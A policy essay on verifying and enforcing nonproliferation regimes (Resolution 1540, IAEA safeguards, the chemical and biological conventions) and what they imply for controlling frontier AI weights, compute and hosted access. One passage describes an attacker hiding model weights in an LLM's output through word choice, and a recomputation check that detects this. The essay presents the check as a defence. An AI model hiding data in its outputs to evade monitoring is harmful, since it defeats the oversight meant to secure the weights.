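The shares are highest for duties that a state can meet with a few sentences of law. One article in a criminal code can fill many rows about prohibited acts, whereas accounting for materials requires separate rules for reactors, chemical plants and laboratories. The low biological figure is the most worrying of the three, because Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both seem to have lacked a dangerous strain.

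These averages are a poor measure of risk because the matrix gives each row the same weight for every country. Only a couple of dozen countries hold weapons-usable nuclear material, so a missing rule on guarding plutonium is harmless in most places and very serious in a few.

The larger problem is that the experts count laws whether or not states enforce them. A. Q. Khan's suppliers included engineers in Germany, Switzerland and South Africa, all of which had laws against this trade. South Africa had passed its law on weapons proliferation in 1993, a decade before investigators found the pipework for Libya there. All three countries would have filled many of the matrix's rows on export control while the network was using their workshops.

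The Committee attaches a notice to the matrices stating that they are not a tool for measuring compliance. Officials who run export controls expressed the same doubt at a forum in Manila in March 2026, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). They said that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer a sufficient measure of effectiveness, and that early detection of risks and companies' internal checks matter just as much.

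### An outside score

The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, tries to assess states' performance as well as their laws. Its *Peddling Peril Index* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) ranks 200 countries, territories and other entities by their "capabilities and demonstrated success" in controlling strategic trade. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso sort its 104 indicators into five areas: international commitments, legislation, ability to monitor and detect sensitive trade, ability to prevent its financing, and adequacy of enforcement. A country that copied a model export law but hired nobody to apply it could fill many rows of the matrix, but it should score poorly in at least two of the index's areas.

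The index is the better guide to whether a smuggler would meet resistance, but enforcement is hard to score from outside. A country with many prosecutions may have good investigators or a lot of smuggling, and a country with none may have neither. The index also covers only trade, so it doesn't show whether a laboratory locks its freezers.

Neither measure can replace covert tests. The United States would do well on both, yet its nuclear regulator gave a licence to a fake company in 2007.

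### A committee without a chair

The 1540 Committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts when the Council discussed its work on 16 March 2026. Each expert had about 32 countries to follow, compared with 21 at full strength. The Committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027. Its experts had begun to update the matrices, and it had asked states to send new information by the end of May.

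The committee lacked a chair because of a dispute unrelated to Resolution 1540. Elected members of the Council normally chair its committees, and all fifteen members have to agree on the chairs as a single package. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) traces the deadlock to 2025, when European governments used the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Russia and China consider that step invalid and will not accept a package that includes the committee overseeing those sanctions. The United States, Britain and France insisted on including it.

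Colombia proposed appointing the chair of the Iran committee separately. Most members agreed, but Russia and China objected because the plan required a meeting of a committee they do not recognise. Meanwhile, the country presiding over the Council each month handled every chair's most urgent tasks. Some members apparently preferred not to do more, because committees that worked normally would reduce the pressure for a deal.

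On 19 August there was still no agreement, and the elected members called the delay the longest in the Council's history (Massoud, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, 2026). On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor the Iran sanctions (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026).

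Even with a chair, the 1540 experts have little independence, because a single Committee member can block what they propose. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts away from regional meetings. Russia wants them to act under the Committee's strict direction.

An AI regime run this way would stop working whenever its members had a dispute over an unrelated issue. The IAEA is a better model because it can keep working while its members argue. Its governing board appoints a director general by a two-thirds majority, with the approval of the full membership, and the director general then hires and directs the inspectors.

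### Inspection by treaty

Verification means checking a party's declarations against evidence that the party does not control. The 1540 process includes very little verification. The amount in the three weapons treaties ranges from a great deal to none.

The IAEA's inspections are called safeguards. A state without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare the operator's books with what they count, weigh and sample, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. Many states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.

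Safeguards exist to catch governments that divert material, and each government remains responsible for stopping thieves. But regular measurement by outsiders also makes it more likely that somebody will notice a theft.

The OPCW inspects declared chemical plants. In 2023 it finished verifying the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles that members had declared. A member that suspects another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection of any site, and the accused state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever done so. Governments may fear embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, or a demand for access to their own sites in return.

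The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members negotiated for years over how to verify compliance, but the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001, in part because inspectors might have learned companies' secrets.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, reviewed what happened when states broke such agreements. Their cases show how each breach came to light:

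| Regime | What outsiders may inspect | A serious breach | Who or what exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540 | What the state chooses to show | No procedure for finding one | |
| Nuclear safeguards | Declared material and some undeclared sites | Iran's secret programme | An Iranian opposition group, in 2002 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Declared plants, and any site on challenge | Syria's chemical weapons | Their use in war |
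| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing | The Soviet germ programme | Defectors |

Routine inspections uncovered none of these cases. Inspections still helped a good deal in Iran, where the IAEA followed up the tip, found violations and later confirmed that Iran was keeping to the 2015 deal. Inspections also force any government that cheats to build a second, secret supply of material, which gives defectors and spies more to notice.

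Finding a breach does not end it, and a state that complies now may stop later. Iran at first kept to the 2015 nuclear deal after the United States withdrew in 2018, then complied less and less as American sanctions tightened. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, because of a dispute over Ukraine. Russia and the United States both said they would respect the treaty's limits, but neither could send inspectors to check. Wasil and colleagues also count Russia's blocking of updates to the Wassenaar control lists as noncompliance. That stretches the term, since the consensus rule allows any member to block updates.

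Events in 2026 exposed both weaknesses again. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that in July the UN's political chief, Rosemary DiCarlo, told the Security Council of a "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's nuclear programme. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera records that lets inspectors account for material they are not looking at. Massoud's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for noncompliance in September. The double veto followed about a week later.

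The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council action, so an AI agreement between them could not rely on the Council to punish either one. Each side would need a response to a breach that it could carry out alone, such as ending the other's early access to its models or warnings.

### Ten bombs' worth of error

Even the best-equipped inspectors cannot account for every kilogram of plutonium. The IAEA expects a measurement error of 1% at large plants that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, that error makes the yearly balance uncertain by 80 kilograms, ten times the 8 kilograms the agency treats as enough for a bomb.

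If the standard error is 80 kilograms, an inspector who wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm must ignore any shortfall below about 132 kilograms (1.65 × 80). A theft would have to be about 263 kilograms, enough for more than thirty bombs, to have a 95% chance of being detected.

Closing the books every month reduces the monthly error to about 6.7 kilograms and the smallest theft that can be reliably detected to about 22 kilograms, which is still nearly three bombs' worth. Over a year, random errors partly cancel, leaving about 6.7 × √12, or 23 kilograms. But a badly calibrated scale is wrong in the same direction each month, so its errors add up to the full 80 kilograms.

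At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium for around eight months before staff found the leak in April 2005. The liquid stayed inside a sealed concrete cell, so nobody had stolen anything, but it contained twenty times as much plutonium as the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

Inspectors therefore also rely on their seals and cameras, so that a thief has to defeat several kinds of evidence at once.

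### What an inspector could look at in AI

An inspector of AI companies would have five main things to examine:

| Object | What the inspector would compare | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use and visits with a declared list | Small or rented sites |
| Chips | Working chips with a registry of sales | Smuggled chips |
| Training runs | Logs and saved copies of the model with a repeat of part of the run | Runs on undeclared chips |
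| Security practice | Locks, permissions and mock attacks with the required standard | Lapses between visits |
| Access logs | Who opened the weights, and how much data left, with what was authorised | Anything that bypassed the log |

Data centres, chips and training runs matter most when checking an agreement that limits how powerful a model anyone may train, while security practice and access logs matter most for one that keeps existing models away from nonstate actors. Researchers have worked more on limits to training, so we need to pick out which of their proposals apply here.

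*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) is a typical proposal. It would enable governments to stop any training run above a set amount of compute. Governments would keep a global registry of chips, license their production and require sellers to know their customers. Some chips would contain tamper-proof counters that stop them after a fixed number of operations, or would work only with a current licence. Auditors would then review supply chains and computing logs as a further check on these controls. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that parts of this system, especially the hardware changes, are not ready to deploy.

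Scher lists 28 ways to check whether anyone is doing AI research that a future agreement prohibits. They include interviews, search warrants, stings, software that monitors employees' computers, and statements signed by five or more employees from different divisions that no banned work is under way. Another is to have an AI system read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations to the inspectors, so that they never see commercial secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system read everything and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it.

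The list also includes keeping models from spreading, but Scher marks this as a preventive measure and not as verification in the usual sense. The distinction is fair because an agreement can require a company to guard its weights, but it is much harder to think of an observation that would prove the weights had not spread.

Random sampling makes large violations fairly easy to find. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, the operator secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned training run, and an inspector can tell from a chip's records what it was used for. An inspector who checks 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 1,000, since 1 − 0.99^300 is about 0.95. If the operator misuses only eight chips, the inspector has to check about 31,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

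Eight chips are enough to run a stolen frontier model and to do a good deal of research. Scher cites a finding that about half the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments needing less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, and he calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Counting chips can therefore support a limit on frontier training, but it can't show that no criminal group has a frontier model.

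### Which checks people have tried

Some of the simplest checks have a long record in other fields. American regulators have kept resident inspectors in nuclear plants for decades, and many companies already run software that watches for employees copying confidential files. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, giving each between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines. Using these methods in an AI company requires no new technology, but letting a foreign or international body see the results is new.

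Checks on a chip's location are close to practical use. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within a 5-millisecond round trip must be less than 500 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the answer but cannot make it travel faster than this. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software of this kind for customers to install. The software would help expose a diverted shipment if the smuggler left it running and kept the chip online.

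Researchers have tested, on small models, ways to verify how a model was trained. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method in which the developer saves copies of the model during training, along with the data in the order used. The developer gives an inspector digital fingerprints of these records, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the files. The inspector later repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to the next. The method caught a wide range of attempts to fake a training history. It shows what data went into a declared model but would not detect an undeclared one.

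The most useful test here concerns theft of a model's weights through its own answers. A busy service sends out so much text that an attacker inside the system could hide the weights in it, a little at a time, by altering the choice of words. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues had a trusted machine recompute answers and flag words that the model would almost never produce. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the original amount, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. Copying a terabyte from a service with a million simultaneous users would then take about twelve days instead of an hour and a half, which gives a security team a reasonable chance to notice.

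Hardware that prevents a chip from exceeding a compute limit is further off. The chip's owner can take it apart in private for as long as he likes, so the limit has to withstand an attack by a government laboratory. No government should base an agreement on such hardware until several of these laboratories have tried and failed to break it.

### Why nobody can verify that a copy does not exist

A check can detect a violation only if the violation makes an observable difference. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so an inspector cannot tell from the original whether a thief has copied it.

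The only sure sign that a model has been copied is another copy of the file somewhere else. To rule that out, inspectors would have to search every storage device in the world, including disks in drawers. Even then they could miss a copy, because an encrypted file looks like random data to anyone without the key. For the same reasons, inspectors could not confirm that a government had deleted every copy of a stolen model.

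Companies can at least make their access logs, the nearest thing to an inventory, hard to falsify. Each entry can include a fingerprint of the one before, so that altering an old entry changes all the later fingerprints. If the company deposits the newest fingerprint with an outsider every day, it cannot later change the entries behind it undetected. An inspector can then check how much data each network link has carried since training began. If a link has carried less data than the weights contain, no full copy has left by that link, unless somebody compressed it heavily. This check misses copies that leave by routes the log does not cover, such as on a storage device in someone's pocket.

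Finding no sign of theft is still some evidence that none occurred. Better monitoring strengthens that evidence but never removes all doubt. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a model, and a 50% chance that the developer would have noticed a theft. If the developer has noticed nothing, the chance of a theft falls to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5%. With a 90% chance of noticing, it falls to about 1%.

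A gap in the record is also more serious for weights than for uranium. If inspectors return to Iran and find the uranium, they can weigh it and begin a new record. If an AI company's monitoring fails for a week, no later measurement can show whether someone took a copy of the weights that week. The company would have to treat the model as possibly stolen from then on, which might mean warning likely targets and fixing software the model could attack.

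### Checks worth building

For unreleased weights, an international body should start with the security checks that a national regulator would make anyway. It could keep a matrix of the results, with entries such as the date of the last mock attack and how many days the company took to fix the weaknesses it revealed. These entries would be far more informative than a row showing that a country has a law against theft, but governments would have to keep the details confidential so that thieves couldn't use them.

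Washington and Beijing will not want each other's inspectors inside their leading laboratories, where a short conversation can give away design secrets. The first START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union offers a partial solution. Inspectors stayed permanently at certain missile facilities and examined any vehicle or container big enough to hold a banned item. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor the data leaving a laboratory over its network links. The two governments could design a meter that counts outgoing data without reading it and build several identical copies. The visiting side would pick some at random to take apart and leave the others in use, so the host would risk being caught if it rigged any of them. Such a meter looks feasible with existing technology, but both governments would have to trust that no unmetered link existed.

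Whistleblowers could help with that last problem, and Scher ranks them first among ways to find secret projects. They should be cheaper than any hardware, and a few insiders revealed a great deal about the Soviet germ programme. An employee who knows of a hidden cable or a theft the company concealed needs a safe way to report it, a reward, and protection from dismissal. Whistleblowing would work less well in China, where an employee who told a foreign body about a security failure could be prosecuted for revealing state secrets.

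A ban on publishing certain model weights would need no inspectors, since anyone could download the model and run the agreed tests. But copies would already have spread by then, so the results could only be used to penalize the publisher.

Hosted access allows checks that don't require on-site inspectors. With another government's consent, a government could send fake customers to providers in that country to see whether they refuse the requests they have promised to refuse. Two rivals could test each other's providers this way several times a month without seeing any code. The fake customers would have to include some with good cover stories and stolen identities, because a provider that turns away only obvious criminals would pass an easier test while still serving careful criminals.

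## Helping states that cannot enforce controls

Covert tests and inspections can reveal that a country does not enforce its rules, but the remedy depends on the reason.

Some governments lack the means to enforce controls. They may have no chemist who can tell a controlled ingredient from an ordinary solvent, and no prosecutor who has brought a case over a violation.

Other states have capable officials with more urgent work. The Stimson Center notes that poorer countries face overlapping demands from treaties, UN resolutions and supplier groups, and that the 1540 Committee's experts may not tell a country which to meet first. A government therefore tends to start with what it already cares about or what a donor will pay for, which may not be its largest risk.

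A few governments profit from lax rules, because a port with few checks attracts business. Lieggi and Sabatini describe in *Malaysia's Export Control Law* how traffickers based in Iran and Pakistan turned to Malaysian ports after Dubai tightened its controls under American pressure. Training Malaysian customs officers would not have changed the government's reasons for keeping controls lax.

Outsiders cannot easily tell these reasons apart. Any government would rather blame poverty than admit to greed, which donors may punish instead of sending money. Governments can also hide a real need out of pride. In 2004 Malaysia told the 1540 Committee that it required no assistance, although it had no comprehensive export control law and little understanding of brokering.

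### What studies of adoption find

Wealth explains part of the pattern. In *Complying by Denying* (2011), Douglas Stinnett, Bryan Early and colleagues compared export controls across countries and found that states with more capacity to govern had more complete controls.

Ambition may also partly explain why governments adopt controls. Richard Cupitt, Suzette Grillot and Yuzo Murayama suggested in 2001 that they do so as a "membership fee" for joining the club of rich democracies. *Explaining Regime Formation* (Heim 2003) used a regression on the Wassenaar Arrangement to test a related idea, that shared liberal values lead states to cooperate. The idea held for developed countries but not for developing ones, the ones donors most want to persuade.

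*Investigating 21st Century Proliferation Pathways* (Starks, 2024) collected more than 800 American export violations from 2007 to 2022 and mapped the countries that each shipment passed through. It found that a country's economic globalisation and its proximity to others affected its chance of being involved in illegal dual-use trade. It found mixed evidence that countries in more supplier groups were more likely to receive such goods. The data include only cases that American authorities found and published, so they partly reflect where those authorities looked.

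Outside pressure is easiest to see in individual cases. American and European experts had advised Malaysia for some time before it passed its Strategic Trade Act in April 2010. The timing had more to do with a new prime minister, Najib Razak, who wanted better relations with Washington and announced the law on the eve of President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit. Malaysian officials interviewed years later gave similar reasons. Help with drafting probably improved the law, but it hadn't been enough to get one passed.

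Malaysia moved faster on AI chips. On 14 July 2025 its trade ministry issued a directive on high-performance American chips (MITI, 2025). *Govt enforces export controls on US-origin AI chips under strategic trade law* (Newswav) reports that companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting or trans-shipping them. The ministry used its catch-all power, so it did not have to wait for a new control list. President Trump had just threatened a 25% tariff on Malaysian goods, and *Malaysia to Tighten Domestic Oversight of US Chip Movements* (Lu, 2025) reports that the government hoped to lower it. The tariff came down to 19%, although the two countries were also bargaining over much else. The directive did not earn lasting trust. The American licence rule of November 2026 singles out Malaysia and four other countries for diversion.

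The effect of aid is harder to isolate than the effect of a tariff. Donors prefer governments that already want a law, and those governments might have passed one without the aid.

### From a law to a working office

A law against exporting a listed fermenter without a licence needs officials to apply it. A licensing officer must assess the buyer, and a customs officer must recognise the machine from a shipping declaration, which is difficult because customs codes and control lists classify goods differently. Since 2024 Malaysia has required licence applicants to declare a product's customs code and its control-list code. If an officer stops a suspicious chemical, a laboratory has to identify it before the ship is due to leave, and a prosecutor has to explain to a judge why the chemical matters.

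The Philippines passed its export control law in November 2015. About 40 government agencies helped write the detailed rules, and the Strategic Trade Management Office began taking applications for export authorisations in July 2020. Its annual report for that year (Strategic Trade Management Office, 2020) lists 29 staff, including chemists, engineers, physicists and lawyers. They worked in three divisions, one to advise companies, one to issue licences and one to investigate violations. By the time of the report, the office had contacted 500 companies, registered 25 and issued two export authorisations.

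The office planned to expand coverage to all listed dual-use goods and the catch-all by the end of 2022, then to financing, transit and re-export by 2025, and to imports and related services by 2028. Full coverage would therefore come thirteen years after the law, even though the country wanted the system and had foreign help.

A 29-person office would cost only about $1.2 million a year, assuming $40,000 per person, including equipment and rent. Customs officers and laboratories would cost extra, though most countries already have some of both.

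The office presents its controls as a way to attract business. It credits them with $300 million of investment and more than 400 skilled jobs. Much of this apparently came from one company, which the office authorised in 2018 to provide nuclear technology services abroad. Some of that investment might have come without the law. But the prospect of investment and jobs is a better argument to put to a trade ministry than the risk of a terrorist attack in another country.

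Malaysia's older system gives a better idea of what happens later. Abd Aziz (2024), in *Malaysia’s Regulatory Updates*, gives the number of permits by year:

| Year | Export | Trans-shipment | Transit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,440 | 7 | 2 |
| 2018 | 2,499 | 264 | 88 |
| 2023 | 2,965 | 29 | 3 |

The export side looks healthy, but permits for goods passing through Malaysia fell from 352 in 2018 to 32 in 2023, while the country's two largest ports handled the equivalent of more than 20 million standard containers. Most of those containers held nothing dangerous, and the small number of permits doesn't prove that smugglers got through. But trans-shipment was the weakness that made Malaysia attractive to traffickers, and such a steep fall is hard to explain by changes in trade alone.

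The system can work when someone provides a lead. Abd Aziz describes a case in which officials received shared intelligence about a crew boat, the Safir Kish 4. They searched it and used the catch-all control to disrupt what they considered a proliferation network.

### Who pays for the help

States can ask the 1540 Committee for help under Resolution 1540, such as legal advice or radiation detectors. The Committee passes each request to governments and organisations that have offered assistance, and they decide whether to pay. Between 2016 and 2022 the Committee received 38 requests from 35 states, about five a year. The Committee's paper on assistance described use of the mechanism as relatively small.

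Part of the reason is that the people who should be asking for help often don't know it is their job. A survey cited by the Stimson Center went to the official contact points of 105 states in 2020, and 34 replied. Many of those who replied had trouble with reporting and were unclear about their role, and those who did not reply may well know less.

The Committee has little money of its own to offer. A trust fund run by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs pays for travel, workshops and training, and depends on voluntary contributions.

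The larger donors mostly work outside this mechanism. In 2002 the G8 countries founded the Global Partnership and promised to raise up to $20 billion over ten years, at first mainly to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The G7 now leads it, and each member chooses and funds its own projects. The US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS) programme spent roughly $60 million a year in the 2010s on legal advice, training and equipment. France funds a programme at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which can draw on its long experience of training police and prosecutors.

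The European Union's Partner-to-Partner programme has offered help to 53 countries, according to a letter from the EU and American programmes in UNICRI's *Domestic Controls* (2024), an issue of a UN journal on Resolution 1540. The two programmes helped Moldova pass a new trade control law and had held seven workshops on drafting one for Vietnam. This work is useful, but the letter gives no figures for shipments stopped or cases prosecuted.

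Relying on so few donors is risky. The State Department also paid for the journal, which in December 2024 was asking other governments to contribute. The next month the new US administration froze most foreign aid, including the account that funds EXBS, for a 90-day review. In July 2025 the State Department laid off more than 1,300 people. The UN General Assembly approved a regular budget for 2026 about 7% smaller than the one for 2025. A country halfway through drafting a law can probably finish it after a year without aid, but one that relies on a foreign contractor to repair its detectors may lose the use of them.

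### Whether the training lasts

Few donors return years later to check on their aid, so the evidence is mostly anecdotes and complaints. In 2002 the US Government Accountability Office found that a radiation monitor meant for Lithuania had spent about two years in the basement of the American embassy because officials could not agree on whether it needed a new $12,600 power line.

Trained staff are harder to keep than equipment. MITI's *Regulatory Updates* (2025) lists the loss of expertise through job rotation among the main challenges of running Malaysia's system, fifteen years after the country passed its law. If a third of trained officers move to other jobs each year, only about 13 of the 100 people trained in a single course will still be in place after five years ((2/3)^5 × 100). A donor would do better to add training on the controls to the customs academy's regular course than to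 fly in trainers every few years. Malaysia has also encouraged companies to form an association, registered in 2023, that will train others in the industry and whose members are not subject to civil service rotation.

Laws also need to be updated. Malaysia's latest review proposed 35 amendments and six new provisions, including rules on expert witnesses and intangible transfers. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* describes plans to let port and aviation officials enforce the act and to let inspectors examine digital data. The ministry had hoped the changes would take effect in January 2026, but by November 2025 it could no longer give a date.

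### The weak points of an AI regime

A regime for AI would not need 193 licensing offices. Most countries have no frontier model to steal and no large stock of chips. The states that matter fall into overlapping groups:

| Weak point | Examples | What the state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Host of large data centres | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia, Kenya | Inspectors who understand building and network security, and a law against stealing weights |
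| Port through which chips pass | Malaysia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Customs officers who can switch on a server and check its chips against the maker's records |
| Place to rent compute unnoticed | Any country with small cloud companies | Rules on identifying customers and keeping records, and an official who can be reached at night |

Among these states, those that host data centres need help most urgently, because one theft there could supply everyone. Many are new to hosting them. Woodward and Rogoyski describe plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in the United Arab Emirates and 2.2 gigawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia, and Kenya's use of its geothermal energy to attract foreign operators.

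Countries new to nuclear power often overlook the need for strong trade controls. In *Correlating Countries’ Commitment to Non-Proliferation with their Level of Strategic Trade Control*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2022) found this pattern when they examined how countries planning or building their first reactor scored on the Peddling Peril Index. A government that has just won a large foreign investment is likely to be thinking about electricity and jobs rather than trade controls.

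A developer that wants to keep its best unreleased weights in a country without trained inspectors should have to pay for inspectors through a fee that the country's regulator collects. Otherwise, it should keep those weights in its home country and run weaker models in the host country. A few dozen inspectors across a handful of host countries would cost little compared with the data centres they protect.

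Testing models is far more demanding. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent evaluation, along with a supply of people who can operate and adapt the systems, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, more than ten times the rough cost of the Philippine licensing office. Governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 with ten members, and Kenya was the only one in Africa.

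Most countries can manage without testers of their own. Many small states rely on the World Health Organization's assessments when they buy medicines, and they could similarly rely on another country's tests of an AI model. They would need some assurance that the testers were not protecting their own country's companies, which is an argument for jointly funding a regional laboratory.

Small cloud companies are the hardest weak point to fix, because even well-trained officials can do little about published weights or the few rented machines needed to run them. Help with patching and backups would protect poorer countries more than help with enforcing controls. Better export controls would not have prevented the 2022 ransomware attack that led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency.

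### Peaceful technology in return for restraint

States accepted nuclear controls partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised them peaceful technology in return. Critics have long worried that sharing this technology gives states the means to build a bomb. Fuhrmann's research supports them, finding that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that the link is overstated. An energy programme increases a state's technical ability, but it also makes a weapons effort easier to detect and gives the government more to lose from sanctions. The two findings are partly compatible, because Fuhrmann found the strongest effect in countries that also faced a military threat.

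The United Arab Emirates has made this kind of exchange twice. In 2009 it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel in return for American nuclear cooperation. The agreement lets the UAE seek new terms if the United States gives a neighbour a better deal. More recently it accepted American export conditions and limits on its work with China to get its AI campus.

A poorer country has much less to bargain with than the Emirates, which have put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024. A deal might require it to outlaw the theft of model weights, keep records of who rents compute and respond to urgent warnings. In return, it could get cheap access to strong hosted models for its hospitals and schools, and early warning of flaws in its networks. The offer is worth only what the best hosted models add over the best open ones, which the country can already download for free. That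 advantage is still valuable in cyber defence.

### After June 2026

Offering a state access encourages it to comply only if complying makes it less likely to lose that access. The state's annual gain from complying is (r − s) × L, where r is the chance that it loses access in a given year if it breaks the rules, s is the chance that it loses access even if it keeps them, and L is the cost of losing access. With invented figures of 50% for r, 5% for s and $20 million for L, complying is worth $9 million a year, more than the $5 million that controls might cost. If s rises to 30%, the gain drops to $4 million, which is less than the controls cost.

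The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off customers who had broken no rule. Kaplow (2014) argues that states deciding whether to comply with an agreement use its track record to predict how it will perform. If so, a single episode like this can make Washington's promises less credible to countries it has never cut off.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though the Europeans were American allies. Few countries could afford to build their own frontier AI, but nearly all countries can store a copy of an open-weight model.

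The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for states that fear a sudden withdrawal of supply. A member state that loses its normal supply for political reasons can buy from the reserve if it is complying with its safeguards agreement. The fuel is stored in Kazakhstan, at the metal plant from which the United States removed highly enriched uranium in 1994. Donors gave about $150 million to set up the reserve.

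A reserve for AI could consist of the best published models on computers that several countries share and control. It should not contain secret frontier weights, because each extra holder adds a chance of theft. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that shared infrastructure of this kind costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which a region or a development bank could raise. The reserve would be weaker than the service it replaced, but hospitals would not have to stop work suddenly.

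The providers' governments should also promise to publish the grounds for withdrawing access to a model, to give 90 days' notice unless the customer state is itself misusing the model, and to exempt emergency services. This promise would be more convincing as a law than as a letter from a minister. But a president who saw an urgent threat would probably find a way around even a law, so the fallback matters more than the promise.

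With a fallback in place, a modest exchange of hosted access for controls is credible. In return for access, a country could agree to a criminal law, customer records and a contact point that answers quickly. It could not reasonably be expected to give up open-weight models or Chinese suppliers, because they protect it against another June 2026.
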